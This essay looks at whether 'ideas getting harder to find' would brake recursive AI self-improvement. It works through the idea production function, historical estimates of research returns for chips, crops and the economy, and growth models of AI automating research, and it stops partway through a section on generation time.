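# What "Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find" Implies for AI Self-Improvement

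## Stating the "complexity brake" as a condition that can be tested

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that in many fields researchers must put in more and more effort to keep technology improving at the same pace. The finding now figures in a debate about artificial intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics answer with the "complexity brake", the argument that each better machine would also be harder to design than the last, so the process would slow down instead of speeding up.

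Better AI could speed up AI research even as each further improvement requires more research. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and in a small growth model, a single number determines that.

### The exchange between Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil

The term "complexity brake" comes from *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. The article disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machine intelligence would set off runaway technical change, the "singularity", by about 2045. Kurzweil relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the observation that measures such as computing power per dollar have followed steady exponential curves. Allen and Greaves replied that faster computers would only run existing software faster. They thought smarter software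 required a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which would come slowly. They used "complexity brake" to mean that the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become.

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a report from the time, highlighted the article's analogy with flight. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough for a programmer to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. Allen and Greaves thought the same was true of the brain, where better imaging kept revealing new intricacies.

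AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a step-by-step summary of Allen and Greaves's article, lists three routes to the necessary software: understand the brain, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected the brake to apply to the from-scratch route as well as to neuroscience. The summary also identifies the argument's weak point, which is that its claims are only qualitative. Knowing that "progress is slow" and "there is far to go" is not enough to work out whether a field will reach a given place by a given date.

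Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), which opened by complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and would work only until it stopped working. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, where the path of a single gas particle is unpredictable but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He conceded that particular technologies reach their limits, as vacuum tubes did, but said that the approaching limit of one pushes researchers towards the next. He also argued that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he estimated holds tens of millions of bytes of design information, so the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come from massive repetition of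 simpler patterns. He also mentioned that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

That last remark has held up best. Cannon (2011) had made a related point a few days earlier in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scanning, and AI developed differently, but the principle held. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Engineers built these systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without first working out a theory of human cognition.

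So the premise that advanced software must wait for brain science is no longer convincing. But the general claim doesn't depend on the field being studied. Each improvement in AI research could take more effort than the one before, whether or not anybody ever explains the brain. Kurzweil's reply doesn't rule this out. The genome argument limits how much there is to learn about the brain's design, but not how much effort each part takes to learn. A smooth curve of computing power per dollar shows the output of research but not the input. The curve could be smooth because the work stayed equally easy, or because the industry kept hiring more people to do harder work. Bloom and his co-authors later found that the second explanation was true for computer chips.

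### The idea production function

Economists relate the input of research to its output with an equation called the idea production function. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the form that most of this debate uses to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, measured in whatever unit suits the field, such as transistors on a chip, crop yield per acre, or the efficiency of an AI system. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. E is research effort, meaning the effective amount of research labour, and c is a constant that makes the units match.

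The exponent λ describes how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate some of each other's work or lose time to coordination, which Ord and others call the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41%.

The difficulty parameter, β, is easiest to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a proportional growth rate:

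growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, a constant research staff produces constant percentage growth forever. If β is above zero, the same staff produces a smaller percentage gain each year as A rises. Research productivity, the proportional growth of technology per unit of research effort, is then falling, which is what it means for ideas to get harder to find. When β is between 0 and 1, a constant staff still adds more to A each year than the year before, even though the percentage gain shrinks. The yearly addition is constant at β = 1 and shrinks when β is above 1.

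With a fixed human workforce, then, any positive β slows proportional growth. Technology has nevertheless kept growing because the workforce grew too. Ord recounts that in Jones's paper, advancing technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, which in turn drove the exponential rise in technology. This is already a feedback loop from technology to research effort, but it runs only as fast as people have and educate children.

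### What changes when AI does the research

Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let A measure efficiency, the amount of AI work done per unit of computing. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so effort is proportional to the technology itself: E = k × A, where k is a constant. Putting this into the idea production function gives

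dA/dt = c × (kA)^λ × A^(1−β) = (constant) × A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A again,

growth rate of A = (constant) × A^(λ−β)

One exponent now combines the two effects from the 2011 dispute. The growing AI workforce adds λ and the growing difficulty subtracts β. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger and falls if β is larger. Researchers usually express this with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when r > 1. Chan and colleagues derive this condition in the same way. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His threshold for acceleration is also one, but away from it the two numbers usually differ (with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, his is 1.5 and the ratio is 2), so a reader who compares papers has to convert.

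The ratio also has a meaning outside the feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) integrates the idea production function over time and shows that A^β grows with cumulative research, net of duplication. At λ = 1, doubling all the effort ever spent on a field therefore yields about 1/β doublings of its technology. When researchers duplicate work and effort grows at a steady rate, the figure becomes λ/β, which is r. This definition applies to human researchers as well as machines, so fields where people did the work can supply evidence.

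Two cases with λ = 1 show how much the size of β matters. In both, the workforce doubles each time A doubles, but the cases differ in how much more work each doubling takes than the last.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in research productivity with each doubling of A | 29% | 75% |
| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| AI workforce, compared with the last doubling | 2 times | 2 times |
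| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 0.71 times | 2 times |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 3.3 years | 1,023 years |

At β = 0.5, the job grows by 41% while the workforce grows by 100%, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is therefore finite, at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 times the length of the first. At β = 2, the job quadruples while the workforce only doubles. Technology still improves by the same absolute amount every year, but its percentage growth falls towards zero.

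Ideas get harder to find in both columns, so a study of either field would find falling research productivity. But productivity falls fast enough to outweigh the feedback from self-improvement only when β = 2. To show that self-improvement would slow down, a sceptic has to establish that β exceeds λ, which is a much stronger claim than that β exceeds zero.

An infinite number of doublings in 3.4 years is impossible. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date a singularity, and a model's equation must stop describing the world some time before that point. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below one, since AI progress will run into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible first. Ord adds that progress can accelerate without reaching a singularity. If its speed were proportional to A × log(A),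 A would outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity. The finite endpoint therefore depends largely on modeling the speed of progress as a simple power of A.

The step from A to E is more doubtful than the algebra. When A measures running efficiency, E = k × A follows almost directly, because systems that need less computing power can be run in greater numbers. But many gains in AI instead produce a more capable system from the same training budget. To get E = k × A in this case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, which they call potentially questionable. Their equation also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and the data needed for training. A shortage of either could hold progress back even if r is above one.

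### Fishing out and the burden of knowledge

The equation does not explain why β would be positive. The reason matters once the researchers are no longer human, because economists have two main explanations, one about the ideas and the other about the people looking for them. The first is fishing out, which means that researchers find the easy ideas first and the remaining ones take more searching. Ord uses this name for β itself, but β also covers anything else that makes progress harder as technology advances, including the second explanation, the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. People respond by studying longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams, so each of them contributes less.

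Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this distinction to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, under the heading "Search Limits". They suppose that AI has taken over every research task and ask whether limits on the search for ideas could still prevent explosive growth. Their simplest equation is dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where φ = 1−β, and growth explodes only if φ > 0. When λ = 1, this is the same condition as r > 1. They consider the evidence that innovation is becoming harder consistent with low values of φ on average, and note that either mechanism can point to a negative value.

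The mechanisms have different implications when AI does the searching. The burden of knowledge comes from the limits of human cognition, so it may not restrain an AI that can take in much more of what is already known. Fishing out would presumably apply to any searcher. In their analogy, AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but the pond still holds the same fish. They add that fishing out could also limit how fast an AI program improves itself.

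If they are right, a β that economists measure on human researchers may overstate the difficulty AI would face. Suppose, as an invented example, that β is 1.5 in some field, λ is 1, and the burden of knowledge accounts for 0.7 of β. Human research there has an r of 0.67. An AI workforce free of the burden would face a β of 0.8 and have an r of 1.25, which would reverse the conclusion. But both mechanisms raise the number of researchers needed for the same progress, so aggregate data alone can't show how much each contributes. The correction may also be small for AI research. Machine learning is a young field in which newcomers can reach the frontier fairly quickly, so if β is high there, fishing out is the more likely cause.

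Allen and Greaves's wording falls between the burden of knowledge and fishing out. Their phrase "more and more specialized knowledge" is very nearly the burden of knowledge, which concerns how much one scientist can master. But they also wrote that scientists must keep expanding their theories in more complex ways, which is a claim about the subject matter. This differs a little from fishing out, because the difficulty comes from each layer of the system being more intricate than the last, not from the easy finds being gone. An AI scientist would still face it. Allen and Greaves were writing about human scientists, who are slowed by both the need for specialized knowledge and the complexity of the subject, so they did not need to ask how much each contributed.

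## Reading the returns off the historical record

Historical data can show how quickly research in a field has become harder, whatever the reason. This requires comparing how fast the technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Bloom and colleagues collected both rates for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy. Their figures yield values of r from far below one to about five.

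### Counting the researchers

Bloom and his co-authors divide the yearly percentage growth of an output, such as crop yield, by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate that number by dividing research and development (R&D) spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. In the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that they divide by pay because researchers' pay rises with everyone else's in a growing economy, so progress per dollar would fall even if the same number of people kept making the same percentage progress. Using spending also allows for differences in talent, because a less able researcher earns less and so adds less to the count.

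Many growth models assume that research productivity is constant, which is hard to refute with data on the whole economy. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, the team behind each product stays the same size, and each team could be as productive as ever while total research grows. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single products as well as the whole economy.

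### Computer chips

The best-known case in "Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year, compounded continuously. To measure the research behind this growth, the paper adds up the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's spending went to chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. With narrower or broader counts of the industry's research, the estimated fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold.

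These two growth rates are enough to work out r. In the idea production function, the growth rate of A equals c × E^λ ÷ A^β. If that growth rate holds steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must be growing equally fast, so λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of technology. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

For chips, this ratio is 35 ÷ 6.8, or about 5. Density doubled more than 21 times over the period, while yearly research effort doubled a little over four times.

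This shortcut doesn't require knowing λ, the parameter for duplicated work. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one, which makes their β equal to 1/r, or about 0.2 for chips. If the true λ were 0.75, β would also be a quarter smaller, and r would be the same.

Chips, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, are far above the threshold of one. With β at 0.2, each doubling of chip density takes only about 15% more research than the one before. Over 21 doublings, those increases compound to roughly 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues likewise find that chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all their cases with a positive β. They explain that research productivity fell fast because the industry rapidly expanded its research to meet demand for a technology with uses almost everywhere.

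### The economy, crops, medicine and firms

The table gives results for the cases where the 2017 paper reports a β. The crop ranges come from two ways of counting research. One includes only work on better seeds, and the other also includes work on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | r, taken as 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
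| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US firms, four measures of growth | Three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
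| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 on the seed-only count |

For the whole economy, the output is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. It grew by about 1.5% a year on average. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, and dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of 0.35. The figure in the table is slightly lower because growth also slowed over the period, and Bloom and colleagues count the slowdown as a further fall in research productivity, but r is about a third either way. At a β of 3.4, each doubling of productivity would take about ten times as much research as the last.

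Crops show much the same pattern. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research on corn and soybean seeds rose about 23-fold in the 40 years after 1969. Cotton is the one exception in the table, because its research productivity rose slightly when crop protection counts as research.

Bloom and colleagues report no β for medicine because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade, not a steady percentage, so a β would depend on the units. The productivity of cancer research still fell sharply, from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. It had been rising between 1975 and the mid-1980s, though, and Bloom and colleagues take this as a sign that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder.

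The results for firms are the only ones near the threshold, but they are also the hardest to interpret because they use sales, stock-market value and employment as proxies for technology. A firm's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to new ideas. In a 2020 follow-up mentioned on the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund used the same method and found falling research productivity outside the United States too.

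The cases are also not a random sample of technologies. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018), in slides also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, say they considered solar panels, artificial light, aircraft speed and genome sequencing, but could not measure the research that went into them. Some of those technologies improved very quickly, so chips may be less of an outlier than the table suggests.

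### Why neither five nor a third settles the AI question

The value of r depends on the unit in which A is measured, so the r for chips is not evidence for an intelligence explosion, nor is the r for the economy evidence against one. Suppose engineers counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area. A fourfold rise in density would then be only a twofold rise in A. The same 43 years of research would contain half as many doublings, and r would be 2.5 instead of 5. In general, replacing A with A^k multiplies r by k and divides β by k, though nothing about the research has changed.

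The choice of measure also affects r in practice. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) also tracks semiconductors by the industry's total factor productivity. Switching from transistor counts to this measure raises β from 0.2 to about 0.3, so r drops from about 5 to a little over 3.

The threshold of one applies only when A measures the research labour that the technology supplies, because it comes from a loop in which doubling A doubles the research workforce. More generally, if each doubling of A multiplies research labour by 2^m, progress accelerates when r is above 1/m. Chips, with an r of 5, would meet this condition if each doubling of density added at least 15% to the research workforce. The economy would meet it only if each doubling of productivity multiplied the research workforce about tenfold.

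The historical record provides little evidence about m, because humans did the research. When an economy's productivity doubles, pay roughly doubles too, so the same share of national income hires the same number of researchers. Denser chips could in principle run more AI researchers, but someone has to manufacture and power the chips, and the software has to make good use of the extra transistors. Moore's law did not work this way between 1971 and 2014, when people designed the chips. The most direct evidence therefore comes from the efficiency of AI software, which is measured in a unit already close to research labour.

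### Disputes over the finding

Researchers disagree less about the data than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable consensus that a constant research effort does not produce constant progress when progress is "measured in a particular way". Researchers mostly disagree about whether that is the right way to measure progress, and what besides ideas getting harder to find could have caused the decline.

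The economist Brad DeLong commented briefly on the working paper in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. He accepted that ideas are getting harder to find by the paper's definition, but asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point. They call their definition convenient and say a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

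DeLong's question is whether a constant staff can keep adding the same absolute amount to A each year. On that benchmark, ideas get harder to find only when β is above one, and chip research became much easier. Density rose about three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. Changing the benchmark doesn't change β or r, but it matters for AI because, with λ at one, this benchmark coincides with the threshold for a self-improvement loop. By this measure, ideas are getting harder to find in the whole economy and in most of the crop estimates, but not in chips.

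Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a more substantial objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth, so anything that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead use patents to measure ideas. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of all private US employers and followed the firms for 45 years. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on R&D gained about 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s about 0.48% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The decline was in the growth that patents don't account for.

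If Fort and colleagues are right, something other than a lack of ideas, perhaps regulation or weaker competition, has held down measured productivity. In that case, technology improved faster than the statistics show, and the economy's r is higher than a third. Defensive R&D, which firms do to protect their market position, would also make the estimate of r too low, because counting it overstates the amount of useful research. Bloom and colleagues list this among the possible flaws in their own reading. However, Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas. That would be a real decline in what research achieves, so correcting for it would not raise r.

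Fort and colleagues' patent results are also easier to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' model than the two titles imply. Patents per dollar measure absolute additions to the stock of ideas, not percentage growth, so the dividing line is again a β of one. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β of 3.4, but not against a β of 0.5, at which ideas would still be getting harder to find in the original sense. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents capture only some ideas, and that the others could matter more for growth. None of this affects the figure for chips, which comes from counting transistors, not from sales or national accounts.

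Fort and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues fit a different β to each field and period. Any two growth rates have a ratio, so some β will always make the equation fit. This is a good reason to treat each r as a summary of one stretch of history. A field may not keep the same r in future, particularly if its research starts growing much faster than before.

Researchers may also have become less able on average as the profession grew. Dividing by pay corrects for this only in part. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, in which case graduates' average pay would understate the rise in pay for a worker of constant ability, and research effort would seem to grow faster than it did. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues test this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth. β for the whole economy falls to 2.5, which raises r from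 0.3 to 0.4, and β for chips still rounds to 0.2. Fort and colleagues also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who show that research productivity falls temporarily when people of differing talent move from production into research. Both points imply a higher r. A thousand copies of one AI system would all be equally able, so this part of the historical decline would not carry over to AI.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues mostly divide growth by the number of researchers working at the same time, although agricultural research can take many years to raise yields and its benefits then last for many more. This could make the estimate of r too high or too low. If research effort has been growing steadily, a fixed delay makes no difference, because effort ten years ago was growing at the same rate as effort today. The delay matters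 when the growth of research effort speeds up or slows down, so estimates of r are least reliable for fields where funding has been uneven.

The errors most likely to make r too high are in the chip data. Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor density grew at a constant 35% a year, and note that any slowdown would only strengthen their finding that research productivity fell. They say something similar about help from other fields, such as materials science, which would make chip research look more productive than it was. Both are sound defences of their finding, but a slowdown or growing outside help would also mean that the true r is below 5.

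Only very large errors would move either estimate across one, though. For chips, research effort would need to have grown 35% a year since 1971, or about three-million-fold instead of 18-fold. For the whole economy, productivity would need to have grown more than 4% a year instead of 1.5%.

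## Replacing researchers with AI in the growth model

Bloom and his co-authors found that, across the whole economy, research effort must rise by about 3% for each 1% improvement in technology to keep growth steady. A richer economy doesn't automatically have more human researchers, but it can build more machines. If those machines can do research, research effort grows as output grows.

In a paper circulated in 2017 and published as a book chapter in 2019, Aghion and colleagues worked out how far replacing researchers with AI could accelerate growth. They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Writers who predict "the singularity" often don't specify which kind they mean. Aghion and colleagues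 read Kurzweil as expecting Type I and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as expecting Type II.

### Four routes to an explosion

Suppose first that machines can do every task in producing goods and services, but people still do the research. Output is then Y = A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is their productivity. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, then

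growth rate of Y = g + s × A − δ

where g is the growth rate of A. Machines now produce the output that pays for more machines, so each rise in A raises the growth rate permanently. This is a Type I explosion, and it could be a slow one. If A kept growing at 1.5% a year, the middle term would take about 46 years to double.

In the second example, machines do all the research and people produce the goods. The idea production function becomes dA/dt = K × A^(1−β), and output is Y = A × L, where L is labour. Better technology raises output, some of the output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. This loop produces a Type II explosion if β is below one. The threshold is the same as for AI improving its own software when λ is one, although here the loop runs through the whole economy instead of a fixed stock of computers.

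The economy-wide β is much higher than that. The working paper put it at 3.4 and the published version at 3.1, so automating all research would not be enough at either value. In their review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

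The third example is the most surprising, because a singularity can occur while people still do some of the work. Let machines do a share x of the tasks in goods production and a share y of the tasks in research. Aghion and colleagues combine the tasks in what economists call Cobb–Douglas form:

Y = A × K^x × L^(1−x)

In this form, 1% more machines always raises output by x%, however few people there are for the remaining tasks. Research has the same structure, with y in place of x. Growth then explodes if

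y ÷ (1−x) > β

The left side is the strength of the feedback. A 1% improvement in technology directly raises output by 1%. The extra output pays for machines, which raise output again, until both output and the stock of machines are up by 1/(1−x)%. Research effort then rises by y/(1−x)%. If this is more than β%, effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

Jones has since marked one step in the published proof of this condition as wrong, but the condition still holds. He credits the economist Phil Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof, and also links to an "elegant proof" by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

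Aghion and colleagues don't put an estimate of β into the formula, but we can do so as a rough illustration. If machines do the same share x of tasks in goods production and in research, growth explodes once x/(1−x) exceeds β. With a β of 3.1, that happens when x passes about 76%. At that threshold, a 1% improvement in technology leads to 4.1% more machines. Because machines do 76% of the research, effective research effort rises by 3.1%, just enough to offset the added difficulty of finding ideas.

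The units of A matter here, as they did for chips. The formula requires a measure of productivity that multiplies all output. "Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find" uses such a measure, standard total factor productivity, so its β needs no conversion. If its β of 3.1 had instead been measured in labour-augmenting units, where A multiplies only labour, it would correspond to about 4.7 in this formula (if labour earns two-thirds of income), and the threshold would be 82%.

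The two shares can differ. This table gives the share of research tasks that machines would have to do at two values of β.

| Share of goods tasks done by machines | Research share needed, β = 0.5 | Research share needed, β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | No share is enough |
| 50% | 25% | No share is enough |
| 75% | 13% | 78% |
| 90% | 5% | 31% |

With β at 3.1, even fully automated research would lead to explosive growth only if machines also did more than two-thirds of goods production. So a high β doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it would require automating most of the economy.

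The fourth example is closest to Good's original idea. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let an AI improve its own productivity at the cognitive tasks. This self-improvement loop could again lead to a singularity in machine intelligence. The loop doesn't involve goods or extra machines, so the relevant β is the one for AI research, not the one for the economy.

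Aghion and colleagues expect superintelligence to have a modest direct effect on output, because physical tasks are essential to production. The effect could be larger if a superintelligent AI did research that led to ever faster improvements in physical production. Their equation for this route gives a singularity in output too, but only because they assume that intelligence can overcome every physical constraint. They note that one could just as well put a ceiling on physical productivity.

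### What bottleneck tasks do to the result

The 76% threshold depends heavily on the Cobb–Douglas form, which assumes that enough machines can always make up for a shortage of people. That assumption fails in many kinds of work. For example, a laboratory with unlimited data analysis but only one technician to run the experiments will not produce unlimited results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It equals one in the Cobb–Douglas form. When it is below one, tasks are complements, and the scarcest task limits total output. Suppose machines do half the tasks, every task starts at the same quantity, and the machines then become 100 times as plentiful. In the Cobb–Douglas form, output rises tenfold. With an elasticity of one half, output almost doubles, and adding more machines could never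 raise it beyond double. If machines did 76% of the tasks at that elasticity, the limit would be about four times the starting output.

The same limit applies to research. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines do a fixed share of complementary research tasks, progress eventually depends on the number of human researchers again. Automating that share makes those researchers more productive once, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate if β is above zero.

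Continued automation makes technology grow faster, but growth doesn't explode. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows exponentially without any new people. With an elasticity of one half, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes effective effort grow by 2% a year. At a β of 0.5, that would sustain technological growth of 4% a year, provided machines stay plentiful.

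Two centuries of automation have not produced the acceleration that the Cobb–Douglas form predicts, which is one reason to think that tasks are complements. Under Cobb–Douglas, capital's share of income and the growth rate should both rise as machines take over more tasks, yet both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Complementarity would explain this stability. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the slowly improving parts of the economy take up more of the total. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and agriculture is the standard example. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the automated share of tasks approaches 100% while capital's share of income settles at about a third.

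Another possible explanation for the historical pattern, drawn from Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that people invented new tasks for workers as quickly as machines took over the old ones. So stable shares don't prove that tasks are complements. Young (2025) provides more direct evidence, estimating the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.4 to 0.5.

Bottlenecks could also survive full automation. Computers have become roughly a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face a thermodynamic limit on how much heat they can turn into work. Economic growth did not accelerate as computers got faster, which Aghion and colleagues take as a warning. They also describe a problem with incentives. If each innovation needs a human contribution and the next one makes it obsolete almost at once, firms have little reason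 to pay for that contribution, and progress could taper off.

### Two recent estimates

Whether bottlenecks prevent an explosion or only postpone it depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated this from US history and found that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

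Jones and Tonetti then simulated a future in which automation produces ideas and those ideas allow more automation, with an elasticity well below one. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last of the weak links, their term for bottleneck tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes by the same reasoning that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

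The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti describe their results as preliminary and call their measurement of past automation "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had become automated and when. A forecast based on past automation will underestimate growth if AI takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did. This is the main complaint in Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. The fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30%.

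Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a conclusion much more favorable to explosive growth. Their model has several research sectors, including software and computer hardware, linked by a feedback loop in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, who can work on both chips and software. A second loop runs through the economy, as higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

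The threshold is low. AI reaches it by taking over 13% of workers' tasks in every sector, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper. Taking over 8% doubles the long-run growth rate.

Part of the gap between 13% and 76% arises because the 76% includes tasks machines already do. If those make up about a third of all tasks, in line with capital's share of income, AI would have to take over about 63% of the tasks people still do. The rest of the gap comes largely from treating hardware and software separately from the rest of technology, because chip research has a much lower β. If the supply of AI labour rose in proportion to chip density, AI would need to do only a little over a fifth of chip research for the hardware loop to accelerate by itself. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research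 does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

In their most striking result, a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. But this simulation and the 13% threshold use the Cobb–Douglas form, which assumes there are no bottlenecks. The six years are also counted from a point when software research is already fully automated, not from today. The column adds that close to the threshold, growth could take many decades to diverge.

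Bottlenecks would greatly change the six-year result. With an elasticity of one half, and AI stuck at 5% of the tasks outside software, even an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise output in those sectors by only about 5%. Larger gains would require the automated share to keep rising. Davidson and colleagues accept this and show that explosive growth is still possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

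The two papers differ less than their headline numbers do. Both allow for an explosion, and in both it depends on the pace of automation when tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti infer that pace from several decades of data on ordinary machines, whereas the six-year simulation assumes a large amount of automation. For the economy as a whole, the slower estimate seems the safer starting point, since 5% automation can't sustain an explosion while the remaining tasks limit growth. It is weaker evidence about AI research, which involves far fewer tasks and where AI systems already write most of the code. If AI could do all of those tasks, human labour would no longer limit AI research, although computing power for experiments might.

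### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

All of these models treat improvement as continuous, with each gain in technology immediately speeding up the search for the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a singularity.

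Ord's example of acceleration without a singularity, dA/dt = A × log(A), could arise even in continuous time if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity were proportional to log(A). The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. If it doubled every year, A would go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, as in a Type I explosion, but A is finite at every date. This is a narrow special case in continuous models, because a slightly steeper equation, such as dA/dt = A^1.001, produces a singularity.

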